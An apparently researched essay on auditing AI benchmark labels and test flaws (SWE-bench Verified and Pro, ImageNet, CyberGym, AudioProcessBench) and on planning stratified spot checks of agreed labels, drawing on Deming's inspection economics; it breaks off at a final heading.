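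In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

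| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which accept only one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for things the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

If these verdicts are right, at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks (82 of 500) were flawed, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The audit gives no error rate for the other 362 tasks, which may also have flaws. OpenAI picked the 138 because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the rest.

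A model's success does not prove that a task is fair, because the model may remember the original fix from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly when the project introduced it.

An audit of failed tasks is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient. *SWE-Proof* (2026) wrote new tests for patches that had passed all the existing ones, and 26.8% of these patches failed a new test that the original fix passed. Some of the patches that failed may have been valid fixes that behaved differently from the original where the issue left a choice open, so the share of wrong patches could be lower.

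### Why several people missed the same flaws

One of the narrow tests concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types of variables, and the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the original fix created. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working patch that uses another name fails. A reviewer who only compares the tests with the original fix will miss this problem because the two match. To notice it, the reviewer has to imagine a different correct fix.

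The audit's example of wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three faults in one function, but the issue given to the model described only one. Since all the tests concern the same function, a hurried reviewer could easily judge them all relevant. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI does not report why individual developers approved these tasks. Many may have lacked experience with the project, since the screening did not require it. The rating scale also let developers keep a task with a problem they rated as minor.

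The later reviewers had an advantage because stronger models had since attempted the tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved only 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. By 2026, OpenAI had 64 attempts by o3 at every task. A working patch that fails a test is direct evidence of a flaw that the earlier developers had to find by imagining such a patch.

Seeing the original fix might also make reviewers overlook other solutions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tested this in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read each issue and its tests, then judged whether the tests would reject a reasonable fix. When the researchers also showed them the original fix, kappa between the two models rose from 0.78 to 0.87, but their accuracy did not measurably change. The comparison covered only 138 tasks (not the same ones as OpenAI's), so it could have missed a small effect. Still,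 it suggests that giving raters more information can increase agreement without clearly improving the labels.

### Targeted and random audits

OpenAI's targeted audit examined tasks that already looked suspicious. A random audit finds fewer errors per check, but it can estimate the error rate of the whole set. The table compares the two, assuming for the random audit that 23% of the 500 tasks are flawed and that reviewers recognise every flaw.

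| | OpenAI's targeted audit | Random audit of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 138 | 138 |
| Flawed tasks found | 82 | About 32 |
| Tasks examined per flaw found | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Conclusion about all 500 tasks | At least 16% flawed | About 17% to 29% flawed |

An auditor can combine the two. Suppose OpenAI had also examined 60 of the other 362 tasks at random and found no flaws. It could then have said, with 95% confidence, that at most 16 of the 362 were flawed, which would put the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark between 16% and 20%.

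The assumed 23% comes from Aggarwal and Hu, who had two models examine all 500 tasks. The models agreed that 117 had tests that were too strict. In an earlier trial on 206 tasks, the models had jointly flagged 89% of the 112 whose tests people had found too strict and 4% of the 94 whose tests people had considered fair. The 112 all came from outside the 500, and the 94 all came from within it. Correcting for these error rates changes the 23% only slightly.

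The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions to the benchmark had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them had solved, so overly strict tests seem rare among tasks that most AI systems solve. This evidence is not conclusive. The researchers treated tasks as fair partly because nearly all the leading systems had solved them, and some unfair tasks would have looked fair if those systems had memorized the original fixes.

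*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much a targeted audit can miss. The study uses 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for programs that classify images. People have relabeled all of them twice, so Guo could compare the original labels with new ones. The last column below is calculated from the study's figures.

| Images an auditor checks | Number of images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all wrong labels found |
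|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50,000 | 11% | 100% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | About 12,500 | 28% | About 60% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 1,892 | 61% | About 20% |

The strictest selection yields more than five times as many errors per check as a random sample would. But correcting only those images would fix about a fifth of the wrong labels, lowering the overall error rate from 11% to about 9%.

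These figures depend on which relabeling serves as the reference. The other relabeling gives an overall error rate of 15.7% and a rate of 69% in the strictest selection. For 14% of images, the two relabelings differ on whether the original label is right, but under both, wrong labels are far more common among images that every classifier fails.

A model's failure on an item does not always mean that the label is wrong. ImageNet-A, another benchmark, contains photographs that classifiers got wrong and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. Guo had a sample of these photographs checked, and about 10% of the labels that the checker could decide on were wrong, a rate no higher than in ImageNet as a whole.

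### A control test with 14 wrong labels

A volunteer checked that sample and also labelled images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that one classifier got wrong however the researchers cropped them. Guo mixed 30 controls among these 400 images. Both relabelings agreed on the controls, half of which had right labels and half wrong ones. The volunteer did not see any model's answers.

The volunteer was unsure about one of the 15 wrong labels among the controls. They accepted four of the other 14, a miss rate of 29%, and rejected none of the 15 right labels. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%, and the true rate of rejecting right labels could be as high as 18%.

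The volunteer also saw 20 of the images twice. They reached a decision both times on 12 of these, and their two answers always matched. Repeat labels alone would therefore have made the volunteer look highly reliable.

The small control test makes the study's corrected results very uncertain. The volunteer found wrong labels on 41% of the 143 ImageNet-Hard images they could decide on. Correcting for missed errors raises this to 57%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 90%.

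OpenAI reports no control test for its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers may have missed some flaws, and may have been too ready to find fault with tasks that a strong model kept failing. A second team's recheck protects against false objections only if that team was not prone to the same mistake.

### Corrections to SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which yielded 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

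OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%. But neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so if the engineers were right, 34% is a minimum. The engineers formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, though they knew that every task they received was suspect.

Scale AI then reviewed its own benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that two largely AI-based audits had flagged, and left 43 of them unchanged. In all, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. These numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control grading, and another 15 reworded instructions that had no defect.

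The team also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, write a solution from the revised instructions, so reviewers did not have to imagine other solutions. The team released the revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests. One success shows that a person can solve the task from the instructions alone, though it does not prove that every valid solution would pass.

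Errors were also common in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems that experts had written and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

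### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. A finding that tests reject correct patches suggests that its models are better than their scores. Because its audit started from tasks that o3 had failed, it was also more likely to find flaws that had lowered o3's score than flaws that had lowered only rival models' scores.

These flaws can affect how competing systems rank. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests they considered too strict, then regraded patches that had failed. Of these patches, 61% now passed. Counting them all as correct would change the rank of 28 of the 30 leading submissions, but this probably overstates the effect, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers loosened tests that neither model had flagged.

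OpenAI's findings did not all serve its interests, however. It criticised a benchmark that it had screened itself, reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised some solutions, and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within five months. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. Scale AI removed 89 tasks, even though it had a reason to defend its own work.

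The outside evidence makes it likely that both coding benchmarks had many flawed tasks, but it does not confirm the 59.4% figure. To check it, someone with no model in the ranking could review the 138 tasks mixed with others that models usually solve, without knowing which were which.

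## Labels on which people and models agree: how small a sample is checked

Having three developers judge every task, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, is expensive. Builders of AI benchmarks now commonly save work by having each item labelled twice, by two people, two language models or two runs of one model. People then settle the disagreements, and the items with matching labels get a small spot check or none.

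Checking only a small sample of the agreed labels saves a lot of work, because labellers usually agree on most items. But labellers who make the same error also agree, so all of these shared errors remain in the part of the data that people barely examine. How much anyone knows about the accuracy of the finished labels therefore depends on the spot check.

### Two hundred traces in AudioProcessBench

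*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can find mistakes in reasoning about sound recordings. Its 3,872 traces are step-by-step explanations that six models gave for their answers to questions about speech, music and other sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, two models from different companies, marked each of the 23,497 steps right or wrong and gave each wrong step one of six error types, such as reporting a sound that isn't there.

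When the models matched on every step and every error type, the trace passed, and people examined only a random sample of 200 such traces. When the models disagreed slightly, two people labelled the trace independently and a third settled any differences. When the models disagreed a lot, someone first checked whether the trace was worth keeping.

Two people independently reviewed the 200 traces. They agreed on error positions more than 95% of the time and on error types more than 85% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that close agreement between the models is a reliable signal.

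As the researchers word it, however, the 95% is agreement between the two people, which doesn't show whether either agreed with the models. If both models misheard a word and marked a correct step as wrong, two people who heard it properly would agree with each other, and the case would raise the 95% even though the models' label was wrong. The figure shows that people can judge these traces consistently. To test the models' labels, the researchers would need the share of the 200 traces on which the people's labels differed from the models', which they could calculate from the same reviews.

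Even if the 95% did measure agreement with the models, many labels could still be wrong. If it counted whole traces, up to 10 of the 200 would have a wrong label, and with 10 errors the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 2% to 9%. If the reviewers could see the models' labels, the true rate would be higher, because reviewers tend to accept suggestions.

Shared errors could also distort the benchmark's ranking, because a tested model that repeats a mistake made by both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus is marked correct. Of the 11 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash came first and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B third, and each comes from the same model family as one of the two labellers. They may simply be better models, but only comparing the passed labels with independent human labels could rule out an unfair advantage.

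### Two changed labels in the CyberGym audit

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real security flaws in open-source software. An AI agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code, and must write an input that crashes the program but not its repaired version. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined whether all the materials for a task concern the same flaw. In some tasks, for example, the description concerns one flaw and the crash report concerns another.

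Ding and Wu ran a single model, deepseek-flash, twice on every task with the same instructions. The two runs gave matching labels for 1,400 tasks (92.9%) and different labels for 107. Two experts independently examined each of the 107, and a third decided when they disagreed. Ding and Wu sampled only 90 of the 1,400 tasks with matching labels, and two reviewers judged each one without seeing the model's labels or reports.

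| Label given by both runs | Agreed tasks | Tasks reviewed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Repaired version still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 98 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the description is misleading | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Two changes in 90 is 2.2%, but the reviewers examined a much larger share of the tasks with reported problems than of the others. Ding and Wu therefore weight each group by its size. Only one group had any errors, so the estimate is

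(149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%,

or about 12 of the 1,400 tasks.

They do not call this an upper bound, because the groups in which reviewers found no errors add nothing to the sum but may still contain wrong labels. As with a clean audit, finding no errors in 40 reviews is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.5%. In a group of 1,134 tasks, that rate would mean about 85 wrong labels, seven times the estimate of 12 for all 1,400. That estimate is also uncertain, since two errors in 25 reviews are compatible with anything from one or two wrong labels in the group where they were found to nearly 40. Ding and Wu also point out that the 7.5% does not allow for reviewers' mistakes.

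The errors that such a small sample could miss also differ from those it found. Both changed labels were false alarms, in which the model had reported a problem that did not exist. An error among the 1,134 would be a real problem that both runs had overlooked. If there were 85 of these, about 28% of CyberGym tasks would have inconsistent materials, instead of the 22.4% that Ding and Wu report. Showing that under 1% of the 1,134 labels were wrong would have required reviewing about 250 of them and finding no errors. Sampling the reported problems more heavily was sensible for confirming them, but it left the number of overlooked problems largely unmeasured.

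The second run and the experts still seem to have improved the labels considerably. One of the two runs was right in 103 of the 107 disputes, and both were wrong in the other four. If we include the estimated 12 errors that the runs shared, a single run would have mislabelled about 67 tasks on average. The full procedure left about 12 wrong, if the estimate of shared errors holds and the experts were right.

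Running the same model twice mainly tests consistency, as does having one person label the same items twice. Ding and Wu therefore say that agreement between the runs does not measure accuracy. In one of the two corrected tasks, both runs reported a remaining flaw based on an incomplete patch, although the repaired version already contained a later fix. In the other, both counted a flaw in a function that the description did not cover.

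Both mistakes occurred in the same subcategory, tasks in which developers had supposedly repaired one copy of some code but not another. After the corrections, 44 tasks remain there. Rechecking all 44 would take less than half as many reviews as the original sample and could show whether the model often misapplied the rule in that subcategory. The two errors are therefore more useful for suggesting where others may be than for estimating an error rate.

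Ding and Wu also used deepseek-flash to help judge whether one agent's successful inputs had triggered the intended flaw. Counting only the inputs that did would lower the agent's pass rate from 85.3% to 78.8%. Ding and Wu acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these verdicts, so the lower figure is much less certain than the labels that went through blind review.

### How often two models make the same mistake

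Two different models should make a better pair of labellers than one model run twice. Zhao and colleagues chose models from different companies for this reason. The benefit depends on how often both models are wrong about the same item.

Suppose two models each mislabel 5% of the items in a large collection, there are only two possible labels, and people settle every disagreement correctly. The last two columns give the chance that a random spot check of the agreed items finds no errors, using the sample sizes from the two audits above.

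| Items that both models get wrong | Raw agreement | Final error rate | 90 checks find no error | 200 checks find no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (independent errors) | 90.5% | 0.25% | 78% | 58% |
| 1% | 92% | 1% | 37% | 11% |
| 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% | 9% | 0.5% |

The final labels in the last row have ten times as many errors as those in the first, even though the models agree more often and people settle fewer disputes. A project manager who looked only at agreement and cost would choose the worst pair. A spot check of 200 would very probably reveal the problem in the last row, but a check of 90 would miss the milder problem in the middle row more than a third of the time.

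Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, measured one form of dependence between models. They tested three models on the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that the models' choices no longer belonged to the same questions, the rate fell to 26% to 27%.

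The shuffled figure is a slightly low baseline because it pairs questions that have different correct options. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of the same question would match a third of the time, and the observed rate is still about twice that.

A match rate of 64% to 74% is how often two models choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used to pick a row in the table. It matters for labels with more than two categories, because two different wrong labels create a dispute that sends the item to a person. If models chose wrong options at random, two thirds of their double errors would be caught this way. With a match rate of 70%, only 30% would be. With two categories, as in AudioProcessBench's right-or-wrong labels for steps, none would be caught, because two wrong labels always match.

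Three models, two of them small, and one benchmark are thin evidence about models in general. Degtiarev and colleagues cite a broader study from 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues, which found that errors correlate across companies and model sizes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both papers predate today's strongest models, but they give little reason to expect that a newer model from another company will make independent errors.

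Dependence also weakens the argument that an answer key must be wrong if every model chooses the same other option. Suppose three models each got 40% of the questions wrong, independently, and picked wrong options at random. All three would choose the same wrong option on only about 11 of 1,500 questions (0.4³ × 1/9 × 1,500). In the MMStar audit, all three chose the same option other than the key's on 117 questions. On another 17, one model gave no readable answer and the other two agreed on an option other than the key's.

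If the models were independent, most of these 134 questions would probably have a wrong key. But the models often choose the same wrong option, so they may all have answered some of these questions incorrectly. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 as candidates for human review. They also report that an earlier version of their software filled in some missing model answers from the answer key. This made the models appear to agree with the key more often, which hid possible errors in it and reduced the count from 134 to 12.

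### Two judges from one family

Independence is hardest to assume when the models come from the same company. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, tested their own company's format for delivering a report with the data and reasoning behind it. They asked 400 questions about four such packages and had two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, grade the answers with the identity of the system that produced each one hidden.

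The two judges gave the same pass or fail verdict on 98.5% to 99.2% of the answers from a large hosted model, depending on the package. Each package had 1,200 answers, so the judges disagreed on about 10 to 18 per package. Each judge also graded 60 of the hosted answers per package a second time and repeated its own verdict on 97% to 100% of them.

Rhodes and Kang say that this is not independent human validation, because both judges and the model that wrote the questions belong to the Claude family. The hosted model that answered the questions does too. If one Claude model misread a table while preparing a reference answer, another could misread it the same way when answering, and both judges would pass the result. Regrading by the same judges would not reveal the error.

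In the main result, the same model succeeded on 96% of questions with the full package and 86% when it could search the raw files. Most of that gap would remain if grading errors affected both systems equally, but not if they favoured answers phrased like the package. Such a bias is possible because the reference answers came from the packages. The company could test for it by having people grade a random sample of the answers on which the judges agreed. Outsiders can't run this test because the company has not released the questions or answers.

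*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for chatbots that handle images. A model served as the judge, scoring the answers that users would receive with different filters in place. Two people blindly reviewed 150 of these answers, 50 from each of three benchmarks. They agreed with the judge on 80% to 92% of the answers, depending on the benchmark and the type of verdict.

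With 50 answers, an agreement rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The sample is large enough to show that the judge is useful, but too small to show whether it is more lenient towards one filter than another, since the 150 answers came from several systems. A difference in leniency matters because the new filter leads its closest rival by only 0.8 percentage points in one setting.

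### Reopening labels because a model disagrees

When preparing the data for their filter, He and colleagues used a model to question labels on which people already agreed. The data consist of 27,819 decisions about users' requests and chatbots' proposed answers. The options were to allow, add a warning, ask for more information or refuse. Two annotators from a group of five labelled each item, independently and without AI help. They agreed on 23,787 items, or 85.5%.

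A language model then judged every item separately. It disagreed with the annotators in 932 of the cases where they had agreed with each other (3.9%). He and colleagues reopened these cases, along with the 4,032 on which the annotators had disagreed. For each one, a sixth person and a second model both proposed a label, and the three annotators who had not labelled the item voted between the proposals without knowing who had made them.

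The obvious test of this method is how many of the 932 labels the vote overturned, but He and colleagues don't report that number. Their published totals give only a hint. The final data contain 4,757 "refuse" labels, but at least one annotator chose "refuse" for only 4,562 items (both did for 3,213 and one did for 1,349). At least 195 items were therefore labeled "refuse" although neither annotator had chosen it.

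The totals don't show how many of the reopened agreements the vote overturned, so the method's value in this project remains unknown. If every human dispute ended with one of the two original labels, all 195 would have to come from the reopened agreements, and the vote would have overturned at least a fifth of the 932. But the sixth person and the second model could also propose a third label for a disputed item, so the number overturned could be as low as zero.

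It still makes sense to use a model's disagreements to choose which of the annotators' agreed labels to recheck. Suppose that 1% of the agreed labels, about 238, were wrong and that the model disagreed with half of them. Reviewing the 932 reopened items would then uncover 119 errors, compared with about nine in 932 agreed items chosen at random. Cecil and Freedman used GPT-5 in a similar way on medical answers, and experts upheld most of its objections.

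The method finds only errors that the model does not share with the people. Even if a complete count showed that the vote had overturned 200 of the 932 labels, that count would not show how many errors remain.

| Share of the annotators' shared errors that the model disputes | Shared errors before the check | Shared errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 50 |
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 800 |

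A model is most likely to be in the last row if it learned from labels by similar annotators or tends to misread the same guidelines. To find out which row applies, the researchers would need to recheck a random sample of the 22,855 items on which people and the model agreed. If they checked 299 items and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 229 of the 22,855 labels were wrong.

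Reopening only the labels that a model disputes also biases the data in that model's favour. Labels that match the model's are not rechecked, so errors it shares stay in place, while errors it avoids may be corrected. If a benchmark's builders later test the same model or a close relative on these labels, its score will be too high compared with those of other models. Concealing who proposed each label does not prevent this, because the model has already influenced which items the annotators reconsider. He and colleagues could have reduced the problem by mixing in a random sample of labels on which the annotators and the model agreed, without telling the voters which these were. That sample would also have provided the missing estimate of shared errors.

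## An audit plan for labelled AI outputs, worked in numbers

A company can plan a random check of agreed labels before labelling begins. In this invented example, two raters independently label 10,000 chatbot answers safe or unsafe and agree on 97% of them. Experts judge the 300 disputed answers and find 150 unsafe. They also judge a random sample of the answers on which the raters agreed, without seeing the raters' labels.

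| Raters' labels | Answers | Checked by experts | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels in the group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 9,400 | 300 | 6 | 188 | 70 to 400 |
| Both unsafe | 300 | 100 | 5 | 15 | 5 to 34 |
| Disputed | 300 | 300 | Settled one by one | 0, if the experts are right | – |

Each estimate is the share of wrong labels in the sample multiplied by the size of the group. The estimates add up to 203 shared errors, so about 2% of the final labels are wrong, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 4.2%.

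If the raters erred independently and equally often, 97% agreement would imply an error rate of 1.52% each (the solution of e = 0.015 + e²) and about two shared errors in 10,000 answers. The experts found 11 shared errors in 400 checks.

Assuming independence only among the unsafe answers gives a better prediction, but it is still far too low. Both raters caught 285 unsafe answers, and only one rater caught another 150. If each rater caught half of those 150, each caught 360 in total, and the other rater also caught 79% of them. Under independence, each rater would then have caught 79% of all unsafe answers. That implies about 455 unsafe answers, of which both raters missed about 20, compared with the audit's estimate of 188.

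The 188 missed answers are only 2% of the answers that both raters called safe, but they are about 30% of the estimated 623 unsafe answers (285 + 150 + 188). The confidence interval for that 30% share runs from about 14% to 48%. Without the audit, the company would report that 4.5% of its chatbot's answers were unsafe, instead of about 6.2%.

### Drawing the sample

The auditor draws the sample from a list called the sampling frame. This list should contain every answer in the final data, because the estimates apply only to answers that could have been selected. If the manager leaves out long conversations to save the experts' time, the audit gives no information about long conversations.

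The auditor samples the two groups (strata) of agreed answers separately, because a single random sample of 400 from all 9,700 would include only about 12 that both raters called unsafe, too few to estimate how often the raters raise false alarms together. If the company cared only about the total number of wrong labels, 19 checks in that small group and 381 in the large one would give the most precise estimate. In the example, the auditor checks 100 answers from the small group to measure false alarms as well.

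Because the experts check the two strata at different rates, the auditor has to weight each stratum's results by its size, as in the CyberGym audit. The unweighted error rate of 2.75% (11 errors in 400 checks) would be too high. A company can add a third stratum of answers that look suspicious, as in a targeted audit, if it weights the results the same way.

Within each stratum, a random number generator should choose which answers to audit after the raters have finished. Auditing the first 300 answers instead would show only how the raters worked at the start of the project, and experts who chose for themselves might prefer interesting cases.

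The evidence for hiding the raters' labels from the experts is strong. In several studies, checkers of census forms and death certificates who could see the earlier decisions missed half or more of the errors. It also seems wise to mix the 400 agreed answers with the 300 disputed ones, though this is a judgement and not a tested method. About 250 of the 700 answers would then be unsafe. Experts who judged only the both-safe group would find six unsafe answers in 300 and might start to expect "safe" every time.

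The company should also recruit and train the experts separately from the raters. Suppose the raters' trainer told them that advice on drug doses is safe whenever it includes a warning. Experts who learn the guidelines from the same trainer will pass the same dangerous answers. The experts should instead learn the guidelines from the people who wrote them.

### How many answers to check

The table shows how sample size affects the estimate if the experts find errors in 2% of the both-safe answers they check.

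| Both-safe answers checked | Errors found | 95% confidence interval for unsafe answers among the 9,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50 to 470 |
| 300 | 6 | 70 to 400 |
| 500 | 10 | 90 to 340 |
| 1,200 | 24 | 120 to 280 |

Many researchers have settled for the first row or less. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, drawn from a November 2022 list. Only 18% of the papers with human annotators estimated an error rate. When researchers checked only part of their data, the median sample was 200. No paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many authors chose a round number or a percentage such as 5%.

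These figures describe past practice and depend on what the papers reported. One researcher labelled all 591 papers and then rechecked the labels, which tests consistency better than correctness. Klie and colleagues acknowledge that a second set of labels would have been better.

They recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole data set if it is smaller. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 456 estimates it to within about two percentage points. A minimum of 500 is a reasonable default for estimating an overall error rate, but it can be too small when errors are rare and serious. In the example, 500 checks would still leave the company unsure whether its raters had missed 90 unsafe answers or 340. It is better to decide how precisely the company needs to know that number before calculating the sample size.

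### When the experts are wrong

A larger sample does not help if the checkers overlook errors. Klie and colleagues cite TACRED, a data set for training programs to recognise relations between things named in a text, as a warning about small samples. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected every item and found errors in 23.9%.

The size of the sample cannot explain most of that gap, because with 20 errors in 300 random checks, the 95% confidence interval is only about 4% to 10%. The later researchers may have used a stricter definition of an error, the sample may have been unrepresentative, or the first checkers may have missed errors. If missed errors explain the whole gap, the first checkers missed 72% of all errors in the sample.

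An auditor who has measured such mistakes can apply the correction from the discussion of medical experts to each stratum. If experts object to a share r of the labels, miss a share m of the wrong ones and wrongly object to a share f of the right ones (their false alarm rate), the true error rate is

p = (r − f)/(1 − f − m).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator, credits the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

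To measure m and f, suppose the company adds 50 unsafe and 200 safe answers with well-established labels to the experts' work. The experts miss 10 of the unsafe answers and wrongly object to one of the safe ones, so m is 20% and f is 0.5%. They objected to 2% of the both-safe labels, so the corrected rate is

(0.02 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005 − 0.20) = 1.9%,

or about 177 unsafe answers. This is close to the original 188 because the experts' misses and false alarms nearly cancel out.

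The false alarm rate is very uncertain, however, because one wrong objection in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The experts objected to only 2% of the labels, so at that rate all six objections could be false alarms. Measuring f precisely would take thousands of seeded answers, so having another specialist review the six objections against evidence is far less work.

If that specialist confirms all six, the auditor can set f to zero and correct only for misses. The estimate becomes 2%/0.8 = 2.5%, or 235 unsafe answers. Ten misses in 50 put the miss rate m between 10% and 34%, and that uncertainty alone gives a range of about 210 to 285 unsafe answers. If the seeded unsafe answers are easier to recognise than those the raters missed, the correction will be too small.

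### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

error rate × chance of detection × cost of an uncorrected error > cost of the check.

The product of the first two terms is the share of checks that uncover a real error. If the specialist has confirmed the experts' objections, the company can take this share from the audit and apply the rule without knowing how many errors the experts missed.

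Suppose a rating costs 50 cents and an expert judgement costs $5. Experts find an error in 2% of the answers that both raters labelled safe, so checking another one is worthwhile if an uncorrected error costs more than $5/0.02, or $250. The same calculation applies to the second rater. One rater alone would have left 353 wrong labels on average: the 203 shared errors plus half of the 300 disputed labels.

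| Check | Cost | Errors corrected | Cost per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second rater for all answers, with experts settling disputes | $6,500 | 150 | $43 |
| Experts judge every both-unsafe answer | $1,500 | 15 | $100 |
| Experts judge every both-safe answer | $47,000 | 188 | $250 |

At these prices, the second rater is the cheapest way to correct errors. A company that loses $30 per error should drop the second rater from the next batch, while one that loses $1,000 should have experts check everything.

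Errors rarely do equal harm, though. A false alarm may only withhold a useful answer, while a missed unsafe answer may injure someone. If only missed unsafe answers matter, checking the both-unsafe group has no value, and the second rater corrects 75 errors at $87 each. Given the confidence interval for the error rate, the $250 could be anywhere from about $115 to $680. The company's estimate of the harm from an unsafe answer is probably even less certain.

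### Deming's argument for checking all or none

A cautious manager might compromise by sending experts 30% of the answers that both raters labelled safe. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued against such compromises when the error rate is stable.

Let k₁ be the cost of a check, k₂ the cost of an uncorrected error, and d the chance that a check detects an error. If experts check a share s of the answers, the average cost per answer is

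sk₁ + pk₂(1 − sd) = pk₂ + s(k₁ − dpk₂).

If the last bracket is negative, every additional check lowers the cost, so the company should check everything. It should check nothing if the bracket is positive, because each check then raises the cost. Checking 30% is never the cheapest choice. With perfect detection, the break-even error rate is k₁/k₂.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a software vendor's guide, retells two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television manufacturer tested every incoming circuit for 30 cents, although only 0.015% were defective and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. The break-even defect rate was 1%, so the tests wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on each television with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Mistakes occurred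 in 0.1% of transactions, above the break-even rate of 0.05%, so the store should have checked them all.

The argument works less well for labels. Deming's rule assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail a final test, so the manufacturer learns about every defect it let through. A wrong safety label often causes no visible failure, so the company has to estimate k₂ and might not notice if the error rate rose above the break-even point.

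The rule also requires a stable process. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, wrote that a manufacturer cannot make rational predictions about products and costs unless the process is in statistical control, meaning that quality varies only at random, within limits calculated from the process's own output. He also mocked a company that found fewer defects after removing eight of its ten inspectors, and whose customers then began returning the defective goods.

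Papadakis (1985) also notes that the rule assumes continuous monitoring. In the manufacturing cases he analysed, full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve the process until full inspection became unnecessary, but several of the manufacturers had not managed this after a long time.

Even a company that should check "none" of its labels therefore needs to keep checking a regular sample. SPC for Excel similarly advises buyers to keep inspecting incoming parts often enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The sample is worth taking because it shows when the error rate has crossed the break-even point, even if the few errors it corrects don't cover its cost.

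### A schedule for cutting checks

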